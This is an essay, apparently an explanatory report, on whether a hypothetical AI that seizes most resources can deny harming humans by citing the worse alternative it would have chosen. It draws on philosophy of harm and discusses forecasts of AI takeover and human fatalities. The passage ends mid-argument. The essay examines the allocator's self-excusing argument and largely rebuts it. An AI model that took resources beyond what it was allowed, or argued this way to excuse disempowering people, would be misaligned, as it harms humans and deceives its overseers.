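# Can an AI Deny Harming Humans by Saying It Would Otherwise Have Taken Everything?

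## What is the argument that any share benefits humans?

Harming people means making things go worse for them, and benefiting them means making things go better. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about an act and still disagree about whether it did harm, because they are comparing the result with different things. This problem comes up in writing about advanced AI. Suppose an AI system gains control of most of the world's resources, leaves humans a small part, and says it harmed no one because humans would otherwise have had nothing. No AI system has that kind of power today, but people have used the same reasoning on one another for at least 2,400 years, and most of the useful thinking about it comes from philosophy and law.

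In 416 BC, during its war with Sparta, Athens landed a force on Melos, an island that had stayed out of the fighting until Athens plundered its land. Thucydides's *History of the Peloponnesian War* (translated by Richard Crawley, 1914) describes a meeting between the two sides before the attack. The Athenian envoys decline to argue that Athens is in the right. They say they want to rule Melos without trouble and to see the Melians preserved for the good of both sides. The Melians ask how serving could be as good for them as ruling would be for Athens. "Because you would have the advantage of submitting before suffering the worst," the envoys answer, adding that Athens would gain by not destroying them.

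Athens itself would inflict "the worst". The Melians asked whether they could stay neutral, and the envoys refused because Athens's other subjects would take a neutral Melos as a sign of weakness. That left tribute or destruction. The envoys called tribute a moderate offer, since the Melians would keep their land. The Melians turned it down, the Athenians besieged the city, and when it surrendered that winter they killed the men and enslaved the women and children. So the envoys were telling the truth about the alternative, and paying tribute would have been far better for the Melians than what happened to them, though it is still strange to call that an advantage.

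### The argument in steps

Some vocabulary helps here. An *allocator* is an agent, in this case an AI system, that decides how to divide resources between humans and itself or other AI systems. A *baseline* is the situation with which one compares an outcome in order to decide whether someone has suffered a harm or received a benefit. A *counterfactual* is a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. The allocator's argument then runs as follows:

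1. If the allocator had not left humans this share, they would have had nothing.
2. An act harms someone only if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been.
3. Humans with the share are no worse off than humans with nothing, so leaving them the share does not harm them.
4. An act benefits someone if it leaves them better off than they would otherwise have been.
5. Humans with the share are better off than humans with nothing, so leaving them the share benefits them.

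Steps 3 and 5 follow from the others. Step 1 is a factual claim about what would have happened. Steps 2 and 4 state a common view of harm and benefit that philosophers dispute. No step depends on the size of the share, so the argument works for one unit or a thousandth of a unit, as long as humans can get some good out of it. It also implies that an allocator with worse intentions, such as one that would otherwise have tortured everyone, could claim a bigger benefit for handing over the same single unit.

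A simple example helps show where the argument could go wrong. Suppose humans hold 100 units of resources, and the allocator can take all of them, leave a little (1 unit), or leave humans alone with their 100. Nothing outside the allocator stops it from choosing any of these. It leaves a little, but would otherwise have taken all.

| What the allocator does | Humans end with | Compared with taking all | Compared with leaving them alone |
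|---|---|---|---|
| Takes all | 0 | 0 | −100 |
| Leaves a little | 1 | +1 | −99 |
| Leaves them alone | 100 | +100 | 0 |

Leaving a little is a gain of 1 compared with taking all, and a loss of 99 compared with leaving humans alone. Both numbers are correct, and the dispute is about which one determines whether the allocator harmed anyone. With only two options, "otherwise" could refer only to the one not chosen, but here the allocator passed over two. The argument uses taking all as the comparison because the allocator *would* have done that, and it omits the option of leaving humans alone, which the allocator *could* have chosen just as easily. Taking all is a *self-made alternative*, meaning an outcome that would occur only because the agent who cites it would choose it or has made it likely. The Melos case has the same structure, with destruction, tribute and neutrality in place of 0,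 1 and 100.

The Roman politician Cicero faced this argument himself. He had backed the losing side in the civil war against Julius Caesar, and Mark Antony later claimed credit for not having killed him at the port of Brundisium. In *Philippics* 2.5, Cicero first attacks step 1 by doubting that Antony would have killed him, since Caesar had wanted him safe. He then grants that Antony could have done it and attacks step 4, comparing the favour to that of bandits who take credit for the life of everyone they have not murdered. Holding back from a crime, he says, is no kindness. He adds that if it were, the men who killed Caesar after Caesar had spared them would never have won such glory, but this point will persuade only someone who already admires the assassins.

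Thomas Hobbes took nearly the opposite view of a spared life. In *Leviathan* (1651, "Of the First and Second Natural Laws, and of Contracts"), he considers a person who promises an enemy a ransom in return for not being killed. He holds that where there is no government the promise is binding, because it is a contract in which one side "receiveth the benefit of life" and the other receives money. This is less outrageous than it sounds because Hobbes thinks that without government everyone has a right to everything, "even to one another's body". The enemy who spares a captive therefore gives up something he was entitled to do, whereas Antony, as Cicero tells it, was only refraining from a crime. So part of the disagreement is about whether the person citing the worse alternative had any right to bring it about. Hobbes's captive has also agreed to a deal, while the humans in the three-option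 case have agreed to nothing.

### Digital minds and the 0.01%

An AI system might end up with nearly everything by seizing it, but a moral argument could also lead to that division. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) set out this argument in detail in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*. They consider minds that run on computers and have experiences and interests of their own. Some of these could be *super-beneficiaries*, which they define as beings "superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources". Software is quick to copy, so there could be enormous numbers of such minds. They could also need little energy. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a case where the energy that keeps one human alive for a month would keep ten digital minds running for a year. These minds might also think thousands of times faster than humans, fitting thousands of years of experience into one calendar year.

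If all that matters is the total amount of well-being, the implication is grim. Humans ought to hand everything over to the super-beneficiaries and, once they are of no further use, die out. Shulman and Bostrom point out that many ethical views reject this, and they compare three policies:

- (A) 100% of resources go to humans.
- (B) 100% go to super-beneficiaries.
- (C) 99.99% go to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans.

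By the standard of total well-being, (C) is about 99.99% as good as (B). More surprisingly, they think (C) may be more than 90% as desirable for humans as (A), because they expect digital minds to make possible an economy many orders of magnitude larger than today's. If total resources grew a million-fold, humans with 0.01% would have a hundred times as much as the whole world has now. If resources grew 10,000-fold, that share would equal what the whole world has now.

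Under policy (C) with enough growth, humans end up richer than they were before the digital minds arrived, whereas in the three-option case they go from 100 units down to 1. Someone defending (C) can cite the humans' gain and doesn't need to mention what the super-beneficiaries would otherwise have taken.

Shulman and Bostrom do not make the allocator's argument either. They recommend raising the chance of (C) in advance, at the expense of both (A) and (B), to hedge against moral error, respect a plurality of moral views, and offer a practical compromise to parties who might otherwise fight. They list (B) because one moral theory favours it, not as a threat that makes 0.01% look generous. They also warn that weighting interests by bargaining strength comes "perilously close to 'might makes right'". Their later paper, *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), suggests preventing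 some of the conflict by preferring to create minds whose wishes do not clash strongly with those of the existing population.

### Would an AI leave humans anything?

People might deliberately arrange policy (C). A separate question is whether a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) would leave humans a share if nobody had arranged it. The people who have argued about this most disagree widely.

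Nate Soares, in the post *But why would the AI kill us?*, argues that an AI with no concern for humans would kill them. It could use the energy in living things and in the Sun, and it would have a reason to get rid of a species that might build a rival superintelligence. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky respond to the objection that humans need very little on the website for their 2025 book, on a page titled *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*. Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, and 800 gigawatts would keep 8 billion people alive. But people don't keep the nearest anthill supplied with sugar, although it would take very little effort. Yudkowsky has also compared the hope for a little sunlight to asking someone with $170 billion for $77, which is roughly the same fraction. The billionaire would refuse, even though he would never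 miss the money.

Paul Christiano disagrees in a reply beneath Soares's post. He thinks an AI might spare humans because it would give up so little by doing so. He guesses that killing them would gain it somewhere between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, so even a very slight wish to keep humans alive, or to see them dead, would outweigh the gain. Humanity would spend more than a trillionth of its resources, about $100 a year in total, on many goals it barely cares about. Soares answers that getting an AI to care even a tiny bit in the right way is almost as hard as fully aligning it with human interests. Christiano still puts the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths at around 50%.

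In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that a takeover by misaligned AI systems would have about a 25% chance of causing human extinction and would kill about half of all people in expectation. Greenblatt says these are rough guesses. John Clark Levin expects a sharper split, with either few deaths or outright extinction. Greenblatt also points out that an AI with only a slight concern for humans might boil the oceans, destroy the biosphere and keep people alive in a shelter. That shelter would be the humans' share, and by the allocator's argument it would benefit them.

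The 2025 post *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a much more comfortable version. Humans survive and live well on a tiny fraction of the available resources, because AI systems value their welfare at least slightly and supporting them takes so little. The post still counts this as a huge loss. About 4 billion galaxies are within reach, and humanity is the only known species in a position to claim them. It might have had far more of them if it had waited, perhaps a thousand years, before building its successors. So even humans who end up richer than anyone alive today could have lost something, if the baseline is the future they might have had without the AI.

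These forecasts are about what an AI would do, and they cannot show that the result is a benefit. They do, however, give some reason to doubt step 1. Suppose Christiano is right, and an AI leaves humans a share because it cares about them slightly. If it had not cared about them at all, they would probably have had nothing. But if it had cared slightly and only withheld this particular share, it might well have left them a different one. The three-option case removes this doubt by stipulating that the allocator would have taken everything, but an actual AI system would have to give some reason to believe that. The allocator can also hardly claim that it was unable to leave more, since if one share takes up a billionth of its resources, ten would take up only a hundred-millionth.

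### Who or what would have left humans with nothing?

Step 1 leaves open why humans would otherwise have had nothing. Suppose an asteroid is about to destroy all 100 units, and the allocator manages to save one. Humans end up with 1 instead of 0, as before, but now it would be odd to complain about the missing 99, because the allocator did not endanger them and could not have saved them. It seems right to call saving the one unit a benefit.

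In the forecasts above, other AI systems might have taken everything instead. Christiano thinks the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover is conflict between powerful AI systems, since a system that grabs resources a few days before its rivals could end up with a much larger share. An allocator in that position might say that it took 99 units only because a rival would have taken all 100. Whether this is a good excuse depends on facts the asteroid case leaves out, such as whether the allocator could have held off its rivals or had helped create the race for resources.

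In another case, the allocator itself would have taken everything, as Athens would have destroyed Melos. The allocator then holds the 99 missing units and could give them back at any time. Steps 1 to 5 are the same in all of these cases because they depend only on what humans have and what they would have had, not on who would have caused the difference.

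## Is a person harmed if the agent would otherwise have done worse?

Steps 2 and 4 of the allocator's argument come from the *counterfactual comparative account* of harm, which many philosophers accept. On this account, an act harms someone if and only if that person would have been better off had the agent not done it, and benefits someone if and only if that person would have been worse off. To decide what would have happened, philosophers usually consider the *closest possible world*, the world without the act that is otherwise most like the actual one. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, defines the account this way and adds that it concerns *overall* harm, the net effect on a person, counting both good and bad.

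The account can explain how a painless death harms someone. Suppose a person dies painlessly in an accident tomorrow. It is hard to point to anything unpleasant that the accident caused, but without it the person would have had years of good life. Carlson (2018), in *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit*, counts this explanation among the account's virtues, along with its simplicity, before criticizing the account.

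The counterfactual account also does better than its most obvious rival, which compares people after an act with the same people before it. Eggleston (2025), in *Some Acts Really Harm*, repeats an example in which a dying patient's pain is getting steadily worse. The best treatment also causes suffering, but less than the illness would have caused. The patient ends up worse off than before, yet the doctor has clearly helped. A drop from 100 units to 1 therefore doesn't by itself prove that the humans were harmed, since by that reasoning the doctor harmed the patient. An account of harm has to consider what would otherwise have happened, and Wingårdh (2026), in *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm*, still describes counterfactual accounts as the dominant ones.

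### Bobby Knight and the philosopher

The account has difficulty with *pre-emption*, where one bad event prevents a worse one that would otherwise have happened. The best-known example in which the same agent would cause either event is in Norcross's *Harming In Context* (2005). Bobby Knight, a real American basketball coach known for his temper, imagines that a philosopher has slighted him. He chokes the philosopher, partly crushing the windpipe and permanently damaging the voice box. But Knight is restraining himself with techniques he learned in anger-management classes. Without them, he would have dismembered the philosopher, whom later writers call Phil.

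If Knight hadn't choked Phil, Phil would have lost his limbs. So according to the counterfactual comparative account, Knight benefited Phil by choking him and did not harm him.

The allocator's argument has the same form. Choking Phil corresponds to leaving humans 1 unit, dismembering him to taking all 100, and walking away to leaving humans alone. In the closest possible world where the allocator does not leave humans that unit, it takes everything, because the case stipulates that it would. On this account, the allocator therefore benefits humans by 1 unit, and the 99 units it takes are not counted.

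Eggleston mostly defends the standard view of harm against Norcross but finds the Knight case convincing and shows how general the problem is. The more malevolent people are, the more likely it is that they would otherwise have done something worse, and so the more of their cruelties count as benefits. The simple account also counts a kind act as a harm if the person would otherwise have done something kinder. In *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, Immerman describes someone who cheers up a sad friend with a few kind words, but who would otherwise have made her happier still by taking her out for a meal.

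Carlson has a separate objection that should worry even people who accept the verdict on Knight. If one option would benefit you and another would harm you, you presumably have some reason to choose the first. Carlson imagines a game of darts in which hitting board 1 wins $1,000, hitting the thin ring around it wins $1,200, and hitting board 2 wins $100. You are good enough to hit either board but not to hit the ring on purpose. Suppose that if you hit board 1, your dart would otherwise have landed in the ring, and that if you hit board 2, it would otherwise have missed everything. Then hitting board 1 counts as harming you and hitting board 2 counts as benefiting you, though you have no reason to throw at board 2.

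The same thing can happen with allocators. Suppose humans can choose which of two AI systems will control their 100 units. The first would leave them 50, but would otherwise have left 60. The second would leave them 1, but would otherwise have left nothing. On the counterfactual comparative account, the first system harms humans and the second benefits them. Humans should still pick the first, so "benefit" in this sense is a poor guide to what is good for anyone.

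### Partial harm, and Hanna's comparison with not trying

Hanna thinks the simple account survives many cases of pre-emption, and he has a point. In one of Ben Bradley's examples, Batman dies of a heart attack just before a flaming cannonball would have killed him. Bradley thinks the heart attack plainly harmed Batman, although he would have died anyway. Hanna replies that it did him partial (*pro tanto*) harm, as life-saving surgery does when it cuts someone open. Partial harm is real, and it gives us a reason to develop gentler surgery, but it need not add up to overall harm. Someone who knew they were about to die either way would have little reason to care which of two equally painful causes killed them.

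A defender of the simple account might say the same about Knight. The choking would then be a partial harm but an overall benefit, which would explain why everyone's first reaction is that Knight harmed Phil. It is less clear that this works for the allocator. Hanna starts from a list on which an act does partial harm if it is bad in itself for the person, brings about something bad, or prevents something good. Choking hurts, so it brings about something bad. Taking 99 units may do so too, if it leaves people hungry or frightened. But it doesn't prevent the good things humans would have done with those units, since the allocator would have taken them anyway. Hanna notices the same gap in cases of painless killing, and fills it with Neil Feit's idea that several events can harm someone together when none does so alone. Feit develops this idea in *Bad Things* (2023), a book-length defence of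 the counterfactual comparative account.

Hanna does not think any of this is enough to handle Knight's case. Bradley had objected that Phil suffers serious *overall* harm, and Hanna agrees, provided that Knight is in control of himself. If Knight could stop himself from dismembering Phil only by choking him, the choking would benefit Phil. Hanna compares this to someone who is starting to turn into the Hulk and can stop the change only by locking the person who angered him in a basement, out of sight, and roughing that person up in the process. Bradley's objection applies only when Knight freely chokes Phil and would freely have dismembered him, because then Knight could also have left Phil alone.

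Hanna therefore changes the comparison for free acts. A free act harms someone overall if that person would have been better off had the agent not freely performed an act *of that type*. The agent's intentions determine the type, but counting all of them can give conflicting results. Knight meant both to hurt Phil and to restrain himself, so his act would be harmful as an attempt to hurt and beneficial as an act of restraint. So Hanna uses only the *fundamental* intention, the one that explains both what Knight did and what he would otherwise have done. Knight restrained himself only as far as was compatible with hurting Phil, so hurting Phil was fundamental. Phil would have been fine had Knight not been trying to hurt him, so by this test Knight harmed him overall.

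This gives a sensible answer in the three-option case. Whether the allocator leaves humans 1 unit or nothing, it acts on the same intention to enrich itself at their expense. If it had not acted on that intention, humans would presumably have kept their 100 units, so leaving them 1 unit harmed them by 99.

The weak point is the word "presumably". Immerman imagines that Knight also has a delusion that hitting people with a baseball bat improves their character. If Knight hadn't been trying to hurt Phil, he would have tried to help him with the bat, and Phil would have ended up even worse off. By Hanna's test, the choking is again a benefit. The same problem arises for an allocator that believes owning things is bad for humans. If it had not wanted the resources for itself, it would have confiscated all 100 units for the humans' own good. The baseline is then 0 again, and the single unit counts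 as a benefit. Such a system would be peculiar, but a definition of harm should not depend on whether the agent would otherwise have done worse in a misguided attempt to help.

Hanna considers another awkward case himself. Knight wants to steal Phil's life savings, and the only thing that will stop him is kicking Phil, because he will then feel sorry for Phil. So he kicks Phil to prevent the theft. Hanna answers that if Knight can't control what he will do later, the kick really is a benefit, and if he can, his fundamental intention is to steal from Phil *or* kick him. That second answer is a bit convenient. An intention to "do this or that" will fit almost any pair of acts, and without an independent way to find out what an agent fundamentally intends, we may just pick the intention that gives the verdict we wanted.

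Hanna's new principle may not apply to an AI system. It covers only free acts, on the assumption that a free agent could have done otherwise, and he leaves everything else under the original account. He says that if the assumption is false, the original account needs no repair. Anyone who thinks that an AI system never acts freely in this sense would have to treat the allocator like a landslide that happened to stop short of the last house, and credit it with the benefit after all.

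### Taking something and taking 99

Fred Feldman keeps the original comparison and asks what is supposed to be harmful. Immerman applies Feldman's idea to the Knight case by separating the fact that Knight choked Phil from the fact that Knight attacked him. The choking was not harmful, because Knight would otherwise have dismembered Phil, but the attack was harmful, because without it Knight would have left Phil in peace.

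An allocator could try to benefit from this by choosing how to describe what it did. "We left humans one unit" describes something harmless, because they would otherwise have had none. "We took resources from humans" describes a harm of 99 units, because they would have had 100 if the allocator had taken nothing. Humans are entitled to complain under the second description even if the allocator prefers the first. This is a good but limited answer to the argument, since the humans' complaint is about the units that were taken.

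Still, Feldman's approach makes it hard to state the grievance precisely. If the allocator had not taken exactly 99 units, it would have taken 100. The approach therefore implies that taking 99 units was harmless but taking *something* was harmful, even though the something it took was 99 units. Immerman raises the same objection about Knight, who crushed someone's windpipe by choking them, an act that should count as harmful in itself.

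Feldman was also writing about facts, or states of affairs, whereas people usually want to know whether an *act* was harmful. Feit notes that Feldman could get around this by treating the attack and the choking as two distinct events at the same time and place, one harmful and one not. But this way of counting events is controversial, and Immerman reports that Feit himself criticises the modified account for relying on it. Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *From Contextualism to Contrastivism in Moral Theory*, gives a good argument against counting like this, using the example of someone who rescues nine out of ten people from a burning building. "Rescuing nine" and "rescuing only nine" sound like different acts, but if each survivor owed the rescuer $1,000 per rescue, nobody would owe $2,000.

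### Could the allocator remove the harm by announcing its plan?

Norcross draws a different lesson from his own example. He thinks "harm" is a little like "tall", which means one thing at a primary school and another in professional basketball. In his 2020 book *Morality by Degrees*, which Eggleston quotes, he says an act harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would have been had the agent done the "appropriate alternative". On this view, called *contextualism* about harm, which alternative is appropriate depends partly on the conversation in which people discuss the act.

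Norcross illustrates this with an example in which his father's will leaves him half of the estate. Without a will, he would have inherited all of it, so in a conversation about his plans to invest the whole sum, it would be true to say that the will harmed him. But suppose he has been a bad son and deserves nothing. In a conversation about that, the natural comparison is with being cut off entirely, and it would be true to say that the will benefited him.

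Klocksiem, in *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm*, reaches a similar view without changing the original definition. He argues that "what would have happened otherwise" already depends on context. In some conversations it is true that Knight would otherwise have left Phil alone, and in others that he would have dismembered him. Carlson reports that Klocksiem's examples depend partly on what people are paying attention to and partly on facts such as the agent's intentions, but doubts that those intentions should have so much influence on whether the *victim* was harmed.

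Contextualism gives no single answer in the three-option case. If people are discussing what humans had before the allocator arrived, leaving humans a little harms them by 99. If people are discussing the allocator's plan to take everything, leaving humans a little may benefit them by 1. This seems to let the allocator cheat, because it could begin every conversation by describing its worst plan in detail.

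This is a serious problem for Klocksiem. Immerman points out that readers of the Knight story are told that Knight would otherwise have dismembered Phil, yet they still judge that Knight harmed him. If attention determined the right comparison, they should change their minds when they read this. Sinnott-Armstrong makes a similar point with a defence lawyer who argues that his client did a good deed by killing only three people when he could have killed five. The judge and jury have to listen to this argument, but that doesn't make five deaths the right comparison.

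Norcross has a better reply, since he requires an alternative to be *appropriate*, and a speaker can't make an alternative appropriate just by mentioning it. He explains this in *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance* (2025) with another of his cases. An agent sits in front of 100 buttons numbered 0 to 99. If she presses nothing, a stranger will suffer excruciating pain. Button 99 reduces the pain slightly, and each lower number reduces it slightly more, down to button 0, which prevents it altogether. She presses 99. Norcross says that people in practically any conversation would compare this with pressing 0, because their moral concerns help to set the comparison, and it is hard to imagine them accepting suffering that is so easy to prevent.

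Eggleston asked whether pressing button 99 would become a benefit if the panel had 11 extra buttons, ten of them worse than doing nothing. Norcross answers that the extra buttons would make no difference, because button 0 would still be there and just as easy to press. Similarly, an allocator that announces a plan to take everything only draws attention to a bad option. It could still leave humans alone, so the announcement does not remove the harm.

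The problem with this reply is that different moral concerns lead to different comparisons, as the example of the bad son shows. Suppose a group of AI systems talking among themselves are all convinced that humans deserve nothing. Even if none of them mentions a threat, the natural comparison for them may be with humans having nothing at all, and on Norcross's view their sentence "we benefited the humans" could then be true. Sinnott-Armstrong raises a version of this worry about the norms of institutions, since violent gangs also have norms.

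Norcross could fairly reply that nothing has vanished. When two people disagree about whether a basketball player is tall because they have different standards in mind, each can be right by their own standard, and they can clear up the confusion by explaining their standards. Similarly, the AI systems could truly say "we benefited you" and humans could truly answer "you harmed us", while both agree that humans have 1 unit and could have had 100. But then the word "harm" doesn't help settle the dispute. If we first need to know what humans are morally owed to tell whether the allocator harmed them, we can't use the harm to show that it treated them badly.

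### Harm compared with what?

Sinnott-Armstrong would have people name the comparison every time instead of looking for the appropriate alternative. On a *contrastive* account, an act is harmful or beneficial only compared with some other act. In the three-option case, the harm of 99 and the benefit of 1 are therefore both real, each relative to its own comparison, no matter who is speaking. He suspends judgement about whether an act is harmful apart from any comparison, and thinks moral theory can do without an answer.

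This counters the allocator's trick, because "We benefited humans" is now incomplete without a stated alternative. The claim is much less persuasive when completed as "We benefited humans rather than robbing them completely."

Contrastivism gives no way to decide which comparison should matter, and Bradley thinks this makes the concept of harm useless. As Carlson sets out the objection, almost every act has some better alternative and some worse one, so it harms people compared with the first and benefits them compared with the second. It would then be impossible to obey a rule against harming and nearly impossible to break a rule in favour of benefiting. In Immerman's examples, giving a needy person $100 harms them compared with giving $200, and a gruesome murder benefits the victim compared with a more gruesome one. Even an allocator that lets humans keep their 100 units harms them compared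 with giving them 10 more.

Sinnott-Armstrong accepts that this sounds unhelpful. Someone who asks whether to donate $1,000 will learn only that they should give $1,000 rather than $100, and should not give $1,000 rather than $10,000. He argues that people can still use such comparisons to judge how strongly to praise or criticise a donor. Humans can also learn quite a lot from them about an allocator that chose the second-worst of three options, but not whether it owes them anything.

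Carlson discusses a proposal by Melinda Roberts on which an act harms people whenever the agent could have done something better for them. On this view, the allocator harmed humans because it could have left them with 100 units, whatever it would otherwise have done. The proposal also gives sensible results in the darts game, but it counts some generous acts as harms. If you give a stranger $1,000 out of kindness when you could have given $2,000, you have harmed the stranger. Likewise, an allocator that never took anything from humans and gave them 10 units of its own would be harming them if it could have spared 11.

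### A benefit that is still monstrous

A defender of the simple account can also accept what it implies about Knight and the allocator but deny that this excuses either of them, since an act can benefit someone and still deserve no credit. Eggleston responds similarly to the buttons case. He thinks pressing button 99 *does* benefit the stranger, whose pain would have been slightly worse if the agent had done nothing, but he adds that "only a monster" would choose that button on purpose.

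Eggleston would not extend this to the allocator. Because of the Knight case, he gives up comparing an act with the closest possible world, and defends comparing it with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing or had not been there. In the three-option case, humans would have had 100 units either way, so the allocator harmed them by 99. His view is close to Immerman's *do-nothing account*, on which an act harms people if it leaves them worse off than if the agent had done nothing to them.

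But a defender of the simple account could still borrow Eggleston's reasoning. Hanna provides some support when he warns that people tend to be quicker to call an act harmful if they think it wrong or badly motivated. That is a mistake because, in Bradley's example, a boulder that falls on someone does the same harm whether or not somebody pushed it. So perhaps people feel that Knight harmed Phil overall only because they are angry with Knight. On this view, the allocator may say that it benefited humans by 1 unit, but humans may answer that it also robbed them, which isn't acceptable just because it would otherwise have taken more.

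Hanna does not apply the warning to Knight, and I think he is right, or at least that the anger can't be the full explanation. Phil has a self-interested reason to wish that Knight had left him alone, and so do humans in the three-option case. They can see that 100 is more than 1 without considering the allocator's character.

Keeping the simple account in this way also has a drawback. Norcross replies to Eggleston that once people know what each button does, they know everything they need to judge the choice, and the extra fact that pressing 99 was a "benefit" doesn't improve the choice "even a smidgen". If that is right, whether the choice harmed anyone makes no difference to how we should judge it. The allocator would have kept to a rule against harming people, so anyone who wanted to forbid what it did would need a different rule, such as one against taking what belongs to others.

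Some defenders of the account are content with that. In his book, Feit questions the common view that there are strong reasons against harming as such. *Feit on the normative importance of harm* (2023), a reply to an earlier article of his, argues that this way of saving the account fails. The outcome of this dispute hardly matters for the three-option case. If harming people is seriously bad in itself, then a definition under which Knight does no harm is probably the wrong one. If it isn't, then the allocator's proof that it harmed no one is unimportant.

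### Doing without harm

Bradley went further in 2012 and proposed that moral philosophers stop using the concept of harm, because he had found counterexamples to all the main definitions. He concluded that harm should "go the way of phlogiston", the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. Johansson and Risberg, in *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, quote the line and disagree. They think that a good analysis can start from the ordinary idea that harming people means having a bad influence on their well-being. But in another paper, which Immerman quotes, they go through several attempts to repair the counterfactual account and find that the pre-emption problem keeps coming back.

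If Bradley is right, the allocator's argument fails, because steps 2 and 4 are about what counts as harm and benefit, and on his proposal neither concept has any place in working out what is right or wrong. "We did not harm you" would therefore be no defence. The allocator would have to say why it was entitled to take 99 units, and what it would otherwise have done does not obviously justify that.

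Humans would also lose the ability to complain simply that the allocator had harmed them, and would have to explain what was wrong with its conduct in other terms, such as property, consent or fairness. Norcross's view has much the same practical result, because he thinks harm has no fundamental role in morality, even though people can go on using the word.

Eggleston's strongest reason for not giving up the concept of harm is that people need it in practice. They try not to harm one another, and they care a great deal about whether someone has harmed their families. Judges deciding compensation claims also need a definite answer about whether a particular act harmed a particular person.

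## Is doing nothing a better comparison?

Phil's obvious answer to Knight is that he would have been much better off if Knight had left him in peace. Immerman builds the do-nothing account on this answer. The account compares an act with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing to the victim, so it no longer matters what the agent would really have done instead.

If the allocator had done nothing in the three-option case, humans would have kept their 100 units. Leaving them 1 unit therefore harmed them by 99, as it does on Eggleston's view, and taking everything would have harmed them by 100. The harm from leaving them 1 unit is the same whether or not the allocator had planned to take everything.

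In *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, Immerman gives three requirements for a good baseline. One is that it holds outside factors fixed, so that nobody blames a doctor for the disease she is treating. Another is that it is neutral, meaning that it replaces the act with something that neither helps nor harms. Dismembering Phil and taking all 100 units both fail this requirement. If the baseline is a terrible harm, an agent can improve on it a little and still do something dreadful.

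The last requirement is that harm and obligation stay independent. Immerman considers comparing an act with the "moral minimum", where the agent meets every duty and does nothing beyond that. This comparison would also count Knight as having done harm. But it fails when a parent can only stop a dog from attacking a toddler by throwing a rock, which injures the dog's shoulder. The parent had a duty to throw the rock, so the moral-minimum test implies that the dog suffered no harm, which is plainly false. Immerman points out that a police officer who answers a complaint with "I didn't do anything to him" is denying the harm, while one who answers "I was just doing what I was supposed to" is offering an excuse for it. An allocator with a duty to take 99 units, perhaps to save a huge number of digital minds, would be in the second officer's position. It might have a good excuse, but humans would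 still be 99 units worse off.

### Starting a process and then halting it

Suppose that on Monday the allocator starts an automatic process that will transfer all 100 units to it unless something intervenes. On Tuesday, with 1 unit left to transfer, the allocator stops the process and says it has saved humans from destitution.

The days matter because Immerman compares an act with doing nothing *during the same period*. If the allocator had done nothing on Tuesday, the process would have run to the end and left humans with nothing, so halting it benefited them by 1 unit. Immerman accepts results of this kind. In a footnote, he imagines that he poisons your drink, changes his mind, and knocks the glass out of your hand, startling you and causing a minor injury. He says knocking the glass away benefits you because it pre-empts the actions of his former self. That seems right, since you have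 good reason to want him to do it.

The account gives a different result for Monday, and for the two days together:

| What is being assessed | Humans' units if the allocator had done nothing in that period | Humans' actual units | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting the process on Monday | 100 | 1 | −99 |
| Halting it on Tuesday | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Both together | 100 | 1 | −99 |

The first two differences add up to −98, although humans have lost 99. The totals differ because Monday's figure already includes the unit that the halt saved. Without the halt, humans would have lost all 100 once the process started. An allocator that admits to a harm of 99 and then asks for credit for the saved unit counts that unit twice.

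A case in Johansson and Risberg (2025), *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*, suggests a way the account could avoid crediting the allocator with any benefit on Tuesday. Phil asks Bobby Knight for directions to the library, and Knight chokes him. Knight would otherwise have given him the right directions. But if Knight had done nothing at all, Phil would have wandered into another building, where Knight's equally violent brother would have choked him. The do-nothing account therefore implies that Knight did not harm Phil. Johansson and Risberg used to treat this as a serious objection and still find it fairly persuasive, but they now concede that the verdict is defensible, because a process independent of Knight was already leading Phil to the brother.

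It seems better to grant that halting the process was a benefit and to object to what the allocator did on Monday. One might instead leave the process out of the baseline because it is not independent of the allocator, but that rule gives the wrong answer about the poisoned drink. If someone poisons your drink and then hurts you while knocking it out of your hand, the rule leaves out the poison and treats the drink as harmless. It therefore counts knocking the drink away as a harm, even though doing so kept you from being poisoned.

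Assessing a whole course of conduct compares it directly with doing nothing, and Immerman allows this. In his example, Batman gives Robin some golf clubs, and the Joker then persuades Batman to take them back. Immerman accepts both that Batman's actions as a whole leave Robin no worse off than if Batman had done nothing, and that taking the clubs back, considered alone, harms Robin. He adds that it is still unclear how a verdict on a group of actions affects the verdict on each one.

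Pogge (2007), in *Freedom from Poverty as a Human Right*, gives a reason for considering a longer period. Suppose your neighbour agrees to look after your garden while you are on holiday during a drought, then lets it die when she could easily have watered it. If we consider only that week, she merely failed to help, since the plants would also have died if she had not been there. But without her promise you would have asked someone else or stayed at home, so over the longer period she caused the damage.

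This matters for AI systems that humans come to depend on. Suppose humans let an AI system run all the farms and power stations, and give up their own. If it then did nothing, they would starve, so on the narrow view any food it handed over would be a benefit, and stopping completely would only be a failure to help. Immerman similarly thinks that an owner who neglects a dog does something terribly wrong, but that the neglect need not count as harm. On Pogge's longer view, stopping could count as harm, because humans gave up their farms in reliance on the system.

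But the longer view can also help the allocator. Suppose humans once had nothing, and the allocator gave them their 100 units ten years ago. If it now takes back 99, its conduct as a whole has benefited them, because they have 1 unit instead of 0. They would protest that the units were theirs by then, as Immerman argues about Robin, who owned the clubs "however briefly". But this is a complaint about ownership, and looking at a longer period does nothing to support it. The longer view works in the Monday and Tuesday case because humans already had their 100 units before the allocator did anything.

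### The hard kick and the nice song

Johansson and Risberg's newer objection is simpler and harder to answer. In their example, Alexander kicks Brian very hard, causing intense pain, while singing him a nice song, which causes fairly intense pleasure. Alexander would have kicked Brian even if he had not sung. The song clearly does Brian no harm. But Brian would have been better off if Alexander had done nothing, because he would not have been kicked. The do-nothing account therefore implies that the *singing* harms Brian.

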